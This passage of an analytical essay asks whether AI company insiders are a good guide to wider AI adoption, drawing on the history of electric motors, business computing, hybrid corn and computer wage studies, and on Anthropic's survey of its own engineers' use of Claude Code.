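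Many of those people may still not be getting what Moore's pragmatists want. After a few weeks away in New England, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI was "still a rounding error in everyday life". He thought few people could point to a tangible new product that they had because of it.

Optimists reply by pointing to the history of software. In *Programming in 2026* (2026), a programmer observes that for most of his career programmers have done things first, and others have later turned their improvised tools into products for the public. For example, programmers around the world were collaborating remotely on the Linux operating system long before many offices tried remote work. He thinks coding agents have sped up this process sharply. But the example also shows how hard it is to predict when others will follow, since it took a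 pandemic to make many offices try remote work.

### How insiders differ from other workers

Sceptics can point to at least five differences between AI insiders and most other workers:

- They can use new models before the public can.
- They can use AI freely, without paying for it or running into tight limits.
- They have unusual technical skill.
- A computer can check much of what they produce.
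- Few laws or professional rules restrict how they use AI.

Early access is the easiest of these to account for, because it mostly affects when other people can do something, not whether they can.

Free use can make insiders a misleading guide to how much others will use AI, though this matters less as prices fall. Someone who pays nothing for AI will use it whenever it helps at all, including for tasks where another employer would not think it worth the money. Free use should therefore inflate how much insiders use AI more than how much they gain per task. If half of what they ask an agent to do is barely worth doing, an employer who pays full price will not use an agent for that half.

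Technical skill should matter less as products get easier to use, as happened when ChatGPT began choosing models for its users. Training and practice will also narrow the gap between insiders and everyone else. But part of the gap exists because AI companies attract people who like experimenting with AI, and that part could last as long as they keep doing so. Optimists can answer that great skill may be unnecessary, since novices often gain the most on simple tasks. This argument is stronger for tasks like drafting a letter than for supervising a dozen agents.

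Nobody can test a business strategy or a child's education the way programmers test code, and such work doesn't get easier to check with time. Kapoor and colleagues think the gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones is growing. In their trial, expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, insiders will become less typical as the models improve, because the models will improve fastest at the kind of work insiders do.

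Optimists expect AI companies to find ways to train models on open-ended work too, perhaps from recordings of people doing it, and they may well succeed with much of it. In an interview that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan himself predicted that AI would do any task people can specify precisely. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify, such as deciding what to do next, because handing it over would expose them to dangers they can't foresee. The amount of such work varies by occupation, and an engineer's experience is little help in estimating how much of a nurse's job would remain.

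Legal limits don't fade with time either, unless someone changes them, but they don't keep AI out altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Those numbers are old for AI, and more doctors may ask now. Still, the difference between the two kinds of task has more to do with liability than with the quality of the software, since a doctor who relies on a wrong diagnosis can be sued.

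Kapoor and colleagues point out that self-driving cars face resistance even though they are safer than human drivers. This is evidence against a reply optimists could make, that rules will change once AI is clearly better than people. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that people can benefit from AI sooner. If reformers succeed, doctors and lawyers could come to use AI much more like programmers do. When that happens will depend on legislators, courts and professional bodies, so we can learn almost nothing about the timing by watching programmers at an AI company.

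## The view that insiders show the direction but not the size or the date

Economists who study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer, agree with parts of both views. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), defined such technologies by three features. Many industries use them, they have a lot of room for improvement, and each improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use them.

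The third feature explains why the benefits take so long. A factory owner can buy a motor, but someone has to invent a way of running the factory that makes good use of it, and a method that works for a printer may not help a weaver. On this view, insiders are good evidence of what AI can do and what kind of change to expect. How much other people gain, and when, depends on complementary investment that each industry has to work out for itself.

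In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David described how enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but see the obstacles just ahead less clearly. He called this "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age.

Economists have applied the label "general-purpose technology" rather freely. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) noted that lists of them had grown to include lasers, and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The label fits AI better than it fits most technologies. In *Who Adopts AI?*, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) used surveys of Danish firms and found that those with machine learning or language-processing software tended to use AI in several parts of the business,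 whereas other advanced technologies were mostly confined to particular functions.

### The electric motor

David made the best-known historical argument for this view in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Economists were puzzled that computers had spread so widely without a visible rise in productivity, and David pointed out that electricity had been slow too. Two decades after the light bulb was invented in 1879, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article about his work. Factories took even longer to benefit fully from electric motors.

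*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes a typical factory in 1880. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts ran from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and an engine breakdown could stop the whole factory.

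Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Many early users replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

In the 1890s some factories switched to *group drive*, in which each of several motors turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors. Managers could run one department while the others were idle, which typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

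Much larger gains came from *unit drive*, with a motor on every machine. Owners could arrange machines in the order the work was done. They could build lighter roofs, which no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. Overhead cranes could carry materials to any part of the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

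A few early adopters knew by 1901 what electricity could do for a well-designed factory. Most manufacturers took decades to follow, and some engineers still defended group drive in 1926.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
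| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The figures above come from Devine, except the motors' share in 1919, which is from David and Wright. According to David and Wright, American manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by more than 5% a year over the next ten years. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise more in industries that electrified more.

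David and Wright attribute the delay mainly to old factories that still worked too well to replace. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities with large power stations cut their rates. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new plants. Changes in the labor market also contributed to the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer.

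Nobody could have predicted the date of the surge from the best factories of 1901, because the date depended partly on utility regulation, a world war and immigration law. To predict its size, a forecaster would have needed to study the few early adopters who had rearranged their factories. The mill at Taftville used electricity only as a replacement for its old power source, and a forecaster who studied mills like it would have predicted savings on power and little else.

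AI is easier to install than electric motors were. But Bresnahan told Stanford News that he expected people to take even longer to find the best uses of computers than they had with electric motors, because office work is so varied. He thought that making aeroplanes has more in common with making bicycles than Walmart has with Stanford University.

### Who moved first in business computing

In the late 1980s most large organisations ran their main systems on mainframes (large central computers). A newer arrangement, client/server computing, divided the work between desktop personal computers and shared machines called servers. It was expected to be much easier to use and change. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, tracked which of 12,545 American sites using mainframes in 1989 had switched to client/server by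 the end of 1994.

Sites with the most complicated systems tended to switch from mainframes last. A popular theory in the trade press had predicted they would switch first, because their staff were the most frustrated with mainframes and had the most to gain. Engineers and scientists switched first, since most of their programs did calculations and had little to do with how the organisation ran. Banks, insurers and local governments were slow because their systems were part of how they served customers and divided up work, so a new system could also require new jobs and procedures.

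Bresnahan and Greenstein call this work *co-invention*, because users have to invent a purpose for the technology and a way of working with it. It was harder for sites that had written their own software. Among sites with complex systems, one with 25 percentage points more in-house software than another could expect to wait 10% to 15% longer before buying its first server. Among sites with simple systems, the same difference added less than 3% to the wait.

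They also tested two common complaints, that suppliers such as IBM had trapped their customers and that computer departments were resisting change. Sites with close ties to their supplier started later, and so did complex sites with a lot of in-house software, but neither group was clearly slower to get rid of its last mainframe. Most sites took much longer to get rid of their last mainframe than to buy their first server. By the end of 1994, about 60% had added server-class machines, but only 15% had given up mainframes altogether.

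The evidence about timing is better than the evidence about gains. Bresnahan and Greenstein knew when each site switched but not how much it benefited. They used the value of the sites' systems and how much people disliked using them to infer that the slowest sites had the most to gain.

If they are right, the first users' results can understate the gains that later users will get. Selection on gains made early results too optimistic in the earlier worked example, where everyone faced the same cost and those with the largest gains adopted first. Suppose instead that an engineering office would gain 10% a year from a new system and would have to spend 5% of a year's output on adapting to it. A bank of the same size would gain 30% but would have to spend 40%, and neither will adopt unless the system pays for itself within a year. At first only the engineering office adopts, and the average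 gain among users is 10%. If better tools then halve the cost of adapting, the bank adopts too, and the average gain rises to 20%.

| Who adopts first | First users' average gain | Average gain after others adopt | Error from relying on first users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who gain most | 35% | 25% | too high |
| Those who can adapt most cheaply | 10% | 20% | too low |

To interpret early results from AI, we therefore need to know why the first users were first. AI companies were probably first both because they do a lot of programming, which AI is good at, and because they have few old systems to replace and plenty of staff who can build new ones. Their gains could be larger or smaller than those other users eventually see, and more data from AI companies won't settle which.

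The same ambiguity affects ordinary companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a study by OpenAI staff and two academics the company paid as contractors. It compares American public companies with and without ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The companies that had it were larger and spent more heavily on research, sales and administration. They may have expected larger gains than other companies, or they may already have had the staff and systems that make AI easier to introduce.

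Later adopters may also learn less from the first ones than they would like. Bresnahan and Greenstein argue that experience spreads best when adopters are alike and those with the most to gain adopt first. Engineers were the first to adopt client/server computing, and their experience was of limited use to a bank that had to reorganise its branches.

### The productivity J-curve

Even for a single firm, the answer can depend on when someone measures its productivity. Measured productivity can first fall and later rise because official statistics leave out much of what firms invest in reorganising themselves, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the *productivity J-curve*.

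Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to organise the firm's data, rewrite its procedures and train their colleagues to use AI. The firm now sells 90 units a year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. But each year the ten produce know-how worth, say, 10 units, which the firm will use for a long time. Accountants would have counted a machine built by the ten as an investment, but they count the wages spent producing know-how as an ordinary running cost and don't record the know-how at all.

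In the third year all 100 workers return to their usual work and, with AI, produce 115 units. Measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start. This overstates the gain in efficiency, because the firm is also using 20 units' worth of know-how that the statistics leave out of its inputs. If know-how goes out of date and has to earn a return like other capital, the firm might need 5 units a year to cover both. The true gain in efficiency would then be about 10%.

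| Year | Units sold | Know-how produced | Cost of using know-how | Measured change in productivity since the start | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 a year | 0 | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 5 | +15% | +10% |

Some of the early loss can be real. If the ten workers spend two years on a system that nobody ends up using, the firm has lost 20 units. Successful projects can be expensive too. Bresnahan and Greenstein describe organisations that ran their old and new computer systems side by side for many months, at great expense, until they trusted the new one.

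The J-curve could also hide AI's effects in national statistics. If 15 out of every 100 such firms are reorganising and 10 have finished, the losses at the first group cancel out the gains at the second, and measured output doesn't change. This is another possible reason AI's effects were visible at Anthropic in 2026 but not in the American economy as a whole.

Kristina McElheran and colleagues (2025) found a J-curve among American manufacturers that adopted AI early, in which productivity fell at first and then rose. Researchers who studied these firms soon after adoption could have concluded that AI was bad for productivity, and those who started after the dip could have overestimated its benefits. According to a summary by Pulito and colleagues, the shape of the curve depended on the firm's age and management practices. So even within one sector, a forecaster would need to know more about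 a firm than when it adopted AI.

The same curve may not apply to chatbots. Pulito and colleagues note that technologies such as machine learning and computer vision usually require investment in data systems and expertise, whereas firms can get generative AI through cheap public tools. A firm that only gives its staff a chatbot may have almost no dip, but if complementary investment matters, it should also expect a smaller rise. By contrast, if every new model leads AI companies to rearrange their work again, they keep making investments that the statistics miss, and their measured productivity could stay below their actual productivity for years.

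### What would count against this view

The main objection is that supporters of this view can explain away any lack of improvement by saying that the firms that bought AI haven't finished reorganising.

David's own record shows the difficulty. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David's reply three years later amounted to advice to be patient. Between 1988 and 1996, output per hour in American business grew by only 0.83% a year, more slowly than between 1972 and 1988. In 2000 David wrote that he had seen no evidence to change his position. Productivity growth had picked up since 1997, but he acknowledged that many economists thought it was too early to tell whether this would last. He also warned that such a transition takes decades and may never pay off. That may be true, but it means neither slow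 growth nor outright failure would have shown that he was wrong.

David himself listed a rival explanation, that enthusiasts had oversold computers. To tell a delay from an oversold technology, supporters of this view need a prediction that could fail, such as that gains will appear first in firms that have reorganised around AI. For example, two similar insurers might buy the same AI system in the same year. One only gives its staff access, while the other also redesigns how it handles claims. The second insurer should do worse for a while and then overtake the first. If both are equally productive five years later, complementary investment matters much less than these economists think. If neither has gained anything, people probably oversold AI, at least for insurance.

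Before seeing the results, researchers would have to decide what counts as reorganisation and how long to wait. Otherwise anyone could explain away a disappointing firm by saying it hadn't reorganised enough. They also can't just count adopters. In the Danish data, having more graduates in science and engineering helped predict whether a firm used technologies such as machine learning, but had little to do with how many AI technologies it went on to use.

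The comparison also needs firms that reorganised without AI, because a better way of working may help whatever tools people have. Ford's assembly-line methods spread through American factories in the 1920s at the same time as unit drive, so historians can't attribute all the gains to the motors. Well-run firms are also more likely to reorganise, and they would probably have grown faster anyway. Anthropic's customers linked their most valuable uses of AI to reorganisation, which gives this view some support, but interviews with them can't rule out either of these other explanations.

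If the prediction is correct, a forecaster studying insurance should look less at AI companies and more at the first few insurers that redesign their claims offices. Those insurers' results would give a much better idea of how much an insurer can gain and how long the dip lasts, though they still wouldn't show when the rest will follow.

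## What the first users of earlier technologies did and did not foretell

Comparing two insurers would take years, and AI may have changed a great deal by the end. Older technologies allow a quicker test because we already know what happened after the first users took them up. For each one, we can ask how well a forecaster who had studied only its first users would have predicted later adoption, uses, gains and economic effects.

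### Hybrid corn

Breeders make hybrid corn by inbreeding strains for several years and then crossing them. Inbreeding weakens the plants, but crossing unrelated strains restores their vigour, and some crosses yield much more than ordinary corn. Ryan and Gross report in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927, and that practically all Iowa farmers were using it a little over ten years later.

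The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross wanted to know how this had happened. Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* describes their plan to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction. The farmers had first heard of the seed from salesmen, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (1955), a report from Iowa State College, puts the average time between hearing of the seed and adopting it at seven years.

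Almost no farmer planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. The share of farmers who had tried it therefore rose faster than the share of corn land planted with it, and a forecaster who counted only adopters would have overestimated its use.

Other regions followed Iowa at very different times. To find out why, Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each region's data, with a separate start date, speed and ceiling (*Hybrid Corn*, 1957). *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) summarised the results for other scientists.

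Farmers in parts of Iowa and northern Illinois had hybrid seed on 10% of their corn land by 1936. In parts of Alabama and Georgia, farmers did not reach 10% until after 1948, and they also moved more slowly once they had started. Adoption was fastest in and around Iowa. At a speed of 1.0 on Griliches's scale, hybrid seed took four years to go from 12% to 88% of the corn land, and at 0.5 it took eight. By 1959, farmers in most of the Corn Belt, the main corn-growing region, planted hybrid seed on almost all their corn land. In the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, it had levelled off at about 30% to 60%.

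Griliches attributed much of the difference in how fast hybrid seed spread, and how widely it was eventually used, to profit. The seed raised yields by about 15% to 20% almost everywhere, but the gain in bushels was larger on better land. A 15% rise adds nine bushels an acre on land that yields 60, but only three on land that yields 20. If the extra cost of the seed were equal to three bushels an acre, the first farmer would gain six bushels an acre and the second would gain nothing.

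A forecaster who had studied Iowa's first users of hybrid corn would have predicted the percentage gain well for most of the country. But the forecaster might also have expected adoption in western Kansas to level off near 100%, as it did in Iowa, and would have been wrong by at least 40 percentage points. Griliches expected adoption ceilings to change as breeders produced better hybrids, so this error might shrink with time. In Kenya, even the gain from hybrid maize varied greatly from farm to farm.

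The start dates depended largely on the people who bred and sold the seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits. Southern farmers were late mostly because nobody had good seed to sell them. Research stations in the South produced few important hybrids until the mid-1940s, and private seed companies faced obstacles in the Southeast.

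States with growing conditions like the Corn Belt's also tended to start using hybrid corn earlier. A hybrid needs a growing season of a particular length, so seed from Iowa was more likely to do well to the east or west than to the south. Griliches calculated the share of parent strains in each state's recommended hybrids that came from the Corn Belt. The correlation between a higher share and an earlier start date was 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match.

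Something similar may be true of AI. Employers that can use most of an AI company's tools and methods unchanged should be able to adopt them soon, but those that need their own version may have to wait until a supplier thinks it is worth building, even if their staff are keen to use it.

Griliches could not explain why some states accepted hybrid corn faster than others by looking at living standards. He thought that the personal differences sociologists studied, such as education, personality and status, help to explain which farmer in a district goes first, but mostly average out over a whole state. If AI is similar, the traits of its first users may help us guess who in an office will try it next, but not which industries will.

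In *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, Sutch disputes parts of the standard story. He argues that the droughts of 1934 and especially 1936 led later adopters to follow the first ones, and that better varieties then kept adoption growing. If he is right, even a perfect study of the first users in 1933 could not have predicted when their neighbours would adopt hybrid corn.

Griliches later wrote that he had not been "entirely happy" with a curve in which adoption simply rises with time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which adoption depended directly on profitability. Such a model is harder to fit but more useful to a forecaster, because it explains why adoption might speed up or stop.

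### Computers, pencils and pay

An office worker's output is hard to measure, so economists who wanted to know what the first users of office computers had gained looked at their pay.

*How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) used American surveys to show that the share of workers who used a computer at work rose from about 25% in 1984 to 37% in 1989. In 1989, computer users earned 38% more per hour than other workers. The gap fell to about 21% when Krueger compared people with similar education, experience and other characteristics, and to 11% when he also accounted for detailed occupations and industries. He concluded that computer users earned roughly 10% to 15% more than similar workers.

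Krueger knew that firms might have given computers to their best workers first. If so, he reasoned, the pay gap between computer users and other workers should have shrunk as computers spread to more ordinary workers, but it had grown slightly. He also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. Their answers averaged $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without them. He tentatively concluded that computer skills raised pay.

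DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, tested his method on tools that nobody would expect to have such an effect. They used three surveys of German workers, each with nearly 30,000 respondents, which asked about many kinds of equipment. After similar adjustments, they found these differences in hourly pay:

| What workers used or did | Pay compared with similar workers who did not |
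|---|---|
| Computer | 11% to 17% higher |
| Telephone | 12% to 14% higher |
| Pen or pencil | 11% to 13% higher |
| Calculator | 9% to 13% higher |
| Sat down for most of their work | about 10% higher |
| Hand tools, such as hammers | about 10% lower |

Pencils probably didn't raise anyone's pay by 12% in the 1980s. People who use them tend to have office jobs, which pay more, and may have skills that surveys don't record. Suppose that office workers earn $22 an hour and all use pencils, while everyone else earns $20 and doesn't. Pencil users then earn 10% more even if pencils add nothing to their pay.

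In the pencil example, the users would have earned more anyway, so they gained nothing from the pencils. This is a different problem from selection on gains, where the first users do benefit.

DiNardo and Pischke also answered Krueger's point about the growing gap. It could have grown even if computer use was only a sign of skill, because employers were paying more for skill in general during the 1980s. They added that the first people to use large computers were often specialists, while personal computers may have spread later to better-paid managers, which could also have widened the gap.

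None of this proves that computers were useless. Studies that follow the same people over time are a better test, and DiNardo and Pischke describe two with different results. In France, computer users earned about 7% more than similar workers, but workers' pay rose by less than 1% when they started using a computer. In Britain, about two thirds of the pay gap remained when the same workers were followed over time. Both studies relied on inferences about who had used a computer in the earlier period, so neither is conclusive.

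An experiment avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the tool. Fairlie and Bahr (2018), in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings*, studied 286 students who started at a Californian community college in 2006. The researchers gave free home computers to 141 of them, chosen at random. Two years later, two thirds of the students with free computers rated their computer skills highly, compared with half of the others. But they found no evidence in seven years of earnings records that the computers had raised pay. In ordinary survey data, people with home computers earned much more than people without.

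The experiment was small and its estimates were imprecise, so it could have missed a real effect. It also took place long after computers had become common, when employers had less reason to pay extra for someone who could use one. Still, it is a clear reason for caution about surveys that compare people who chose a tool with people who didn't.

The pay gap between people who used computers at work and those who didn't lasted for a long time. *Computer Use and the U.S. Wage Distribution, 1984-2003* (Valletta, 2006) reports that the gap peaked in 1993 and was still about 17% in 2003, when the share of Americans who used a computer at work had reached 57%. In one sense the first users were a good leading indicator, because later users also earned more than non-users by a similar margin. But the gap doesn't show that getting a computer raised people's pay by 17%, since a gap between pencil users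 and everyone else could last just as long without pencils raising anyone's pay.

The pay gap was less useful for predicting effects on the whole economy. Krueger estimated that the spread of computers explained between a third and a half of the increase in education's pay advantage between 1984 and 1989. Using different measures of education, Valletta attributed about a third of the increase in graduates' pay advantage over the longer period to computers. But he found little net effect on overall pay inequality, because computer use was also associated with smaller pay differences among graduates.

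Estimates of the effect on output varied even more. DiNardo and Pischke cite researchers who calculated that computers should have added 0.38% a year to American output in the mid-1980s if Krueger's gap reflected higher productivity. Using standard growth accounting, those researchers found only 0.16%. Another study, based on data from individual firms, implied about 1%, but the firms that bought computers may already have been more productive.

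Research on AI can go wrong in the same way. If engineers at an AI company produce more than engineers elsewhere, some of the difference may have existed before any of them used AI. Comparing the same engineers before and after they started using AI helps, although their colleagues, projects and managers may also have changed.

### Which jobs left the pioneer cities

Corn and computers are single cases, but Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024) followed 1,286 technologies in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, including smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning. They used patents to find the American cities that pioneered each technology, then searched 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 to see where employers wanted people to work with it.

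At first, the jobs clustered in the pioneer cities. They then spread so slowly that an even distribution across the country would take more than 50 years. That figure is a linear extrapolation well beyond the evidence, because the researchers had little data on technologies more than 30 years old.

Different jobs spread at different speeds. By the same kind of extrapolation, pioneer cities would keep an advantage in a technology's high-skill jobs for about 45 years and in its low-skill jobs for about 31. Jobs using a technology spread about two and a half times as fast as jobs researching, developing or producing it. That ratio is uncertain, because the method for sorting job advertisements into these two groups was right only about two thirds of the time. But smartphones fit the general pattern, since engineers still develop them mainly in Silicon Valley while people all over the country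 sell and repair them.

This limits what we can learn from hiring at an AI company. If it hires more researchers, we may learn very little about hiring elsewhere, because most other places may never have many such jobs. Its accountants and recruiters, who use AI without developing it, are a more promising guide.

The mix of skills also changed slowly. In the year a technology took off, about 57% of the job postings that mentioned it required a degree, and 30 years later about 50% did. Kalyani and colleagues attribute part of this change to standardisation, which lets people with less education use a technology as it matures. They found no sign that extra training or experience explained the change. A forecaster who looked only at a technology's first users would have overestimated the later share of jobs requiring a degree, but only by about seven percentage points.

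Jobs spread much faster between cities and between firms than between industries. The researchers' measure of concentration fell by 1.8% a year across cities and 1.6% across large firms, but only 0.4% across industries, where the true figure could be zero. On this evidence, a software firm in Ohio is more likely to follow a software firm in California than a hospital near the California firm is. AI companies may therefore be a poor guide to how AI will spread in the health service.

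The job advertisements may make diffusion look slower than it was, because employers can stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it. Few now mention that an office job involves email, for example. The data also cover only new jobs, so they can't show how many existing jobs a technology eliminated, which is a serious gap for people who want to know what AI will do to total employment.

### Faster arrival, unequal use

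Comparisons between countries show why adoption and intensity of use need separate forecasts. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) used data from the past two centuries to show that newer technologies reached poor countries after much shorter delays than older ones had. But after a technology arrived, the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they used it was wider for newer technologies. In the paper's model, these two trends account for most of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

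A country's first few mobile phones or computers mark the technology's arrival but add little to the country's output, so dates of first use alone would have made poor countries seem to be catching up. Similarly, most employers could have some AI within a few years and still use far less of it per worker than AI companies do.

Shorter delays support the expectation that AI will spread quickly, but they make it harder to estimate the lag between early adopters and everyone else. Anthropic points out that electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farm households after cities had it. Home computers took about 20 years to spread from early adopters to most American homes, and hybrid corn took at least 12 years to spread from Iowa to parts of Alabama. A forecaster could reasonably expect AI's lag to be shorter than any of these, but they vary too much to show how much shorter.

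### When early enthusiasm is a bad sign

The technologies discussed so far all eventually caught on, at least in many places. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Eric Anderson and colleagues (2015) studied new products, which often didn't. They found that some customers of a convenience store chain repeatedly bought new products that soon failed. When these customers bought another new product, it was more likely to fail too, and more so if they kept buying it. The same was true of customers who liked existing products that few others bought.

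Most people, including a shop manager who looked only at early sales, would have taken these customers' purchases as a good sign. Once the researchers knew the customers' record, they could use the purchases as a warning.

New snacks are very different from AI. Shops can drop a poorly selling product within months, and a customer's odd taste in drinks may not predict how well that person chooses software. But the study does suggest a way to check the judgment of AI insiders. Before copying how they work, other firms could ask which tools and methods these insiders were excited about two years ago and how many they still use.

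Early adopters can also influence the people whose behaviour they are supposed to predict. In 2014, undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could each claim $100 in bitcoin. Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker made some students wait longer than others, in an experiment reported in *When Early Adopters Don't Adopt* (2017). Students who had been quick to sign up were more likely to give up their bitcoin if their classmates received theirs first. Other students around them then became more likely to give theirs up too.

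These students seem to have lost interest in bitcoin partly because they were no longer ahead of everyone else, and their loss of interest then spread. They had not learned that bitcoin was less useful than they had thought. Early enthusiasm can therefore come partly from the pleasure of being early, which later users won't share. It can also help a technology spread, as it did when Iowa farmers persuaded their neighbours. When that happens, the first users partly cause the later adoption, so how well they predict it depends on how much they influence others.

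### Why case lists flatter early adopters

Historians mostly write about technologies that succeeded, so they leave out most of the ones that enthusiasts adopted but few others did. If enthusiasts adopt 20 new technologies and five catch on, early adoption correctly predicted success only a quarter of the time, but a historian will probably study only those five.

This bias affects nearly all the evidence above. Griliches studied hybrid corn because it had transformed American farming. Kalyani and colleagues chose technologies that appeared repeatedly in influential patents. They found that the less commercially important ones spread in much the same way as the others, which is reassuring, but their sample excludes any technology that never appeared in an influential patent.

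The bias is strongest for the question of whether a technology will catch on. That question is now less open for AI as a whole. In a 2025 Gallup survey cited by Anthropic, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work. But it remains open for particular ways of using AI. Insiders may run dozens of agents at once or have agents check each other's work, and we don't yet know which of these habits other people will adopt. We can't learn this from a list of successful technologies, because nobody wrote a history of the working methods that early users of electricity or computers tried and abandoned.

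### The cases against the four targets

The table rates how useful each group of first users would have been to a forecaster. A dash means the research didn't measure the outcome in a way that allows a rating.

| First users | Adoption | Manner of use | Gain per user | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa farmers with hybrid corn | Good in the Corn Belt, too high further west | Poor at first, because trials were small | Good in percentages, poor in profit | – |
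| Factories with electric motors | Right direction, no date | Poor, except at the few redesigned factories | Poor, with the same exception | Right direction, no date |
| Office workers with computers | Right direction | – | Doubtful, because users were already better paid | Poor |
| Pioneer cities (Kalyani and colleagues) | Right direction, but slow | Better for jobs using a technology than for jobs developing it | – | – |
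| Rich countries (Comin and Mestieri) | Good, with shrinking lags | Poor, because intensity diverged | – | Poor, because incomes diverged |
| Convenience-store customers (Anderson and colleagues) | Misleading for some groups | – | – | – |

The table mostly supports the view that insiders show the direction of change but not its size or timing. First users foretold adoption best, but the habit of studying successes also inflates those results the most. They were a worse guide to how intensively other people would use a technology, and none of the cases gives a reliable way to estimate the lag.

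Hybrid corn is the one clear case in which early users' gains predicted later users' gains. Breeders had adapted the seed to each region before most farmers there had to decide whether to buy it, and researchers could compare yields instead of inferring gains from wages. For the same reasons, an early AI result deserves more trust when a supplier has already adapted the tool to later users' work and someone has measured the output directly.

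## What AI developers found when they studied their own staff

An AI developer that studies its own staff can measure their output directly, because it has records of what each person produced and how much AI they used. Such self-studies can therefore avoid some of the guesswork in the research on office computers and pay. But the developer also chooses the measures, employs the people who answer the questions and sells the product. Anthropic has published two detailed self-studies, one about how its engineers use AI and one about how AI has changed its jobs and hiring.

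### Anthropic's survey of its engineers

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August of that year. On average, the respondents thought they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. For a year earlier, they estimated 28% and 20%.

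The session records also show people relying on Claude more. The longest run of actions Claude took without human input in a session averaged about 21 in August, up from about 10 in February. Merged pull requests (changes accepted into the shared code) per engineer per day rose by 67% when the engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so the increase includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time.

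More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. If they used Claude in 59% of their work, this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did (0.59 × 0.27). It included useful but minor jobs, such as tidying old code and building dashboards. People usually do their most valuable tasks first, so a 50% rise in the amount of work probably meant a smaller rise in its value.

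Of the 132 respondents, 68 volunteered by answering a post on internal message channels. The other 64 were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, a response rate of 31%. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. If the 31% who replied gained 50% and the other 69% gained 30%, the average for everyone contacted would be 36%. Anthropic noted that people with strong negative opinions may also have been more likely to respond, which would lower the average. The company could use its own records to check whether respondents used Claude more than other staff did.

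Respondents also had to give their names in the first question of Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*. Anthropic acknowledged that employees may exaggerate how much the company's product helps them when they know colleagues will read their answers. Names let researchers match answers to records of what people did, but an outside firm could do the matching and give Anthropic only anonymous data.

The answer options may also have raised the average. Of the eight options for the productivity question, six were gains, one was no significant change and one covered losses of any size. The highest option was a gain of more than 100%, which 14% of respondents chose. Counting each of those gains as 200% instead of 110% would raise the average by about 13 percentage points, so the 50% figure is sensitive to the value assumed for that option.

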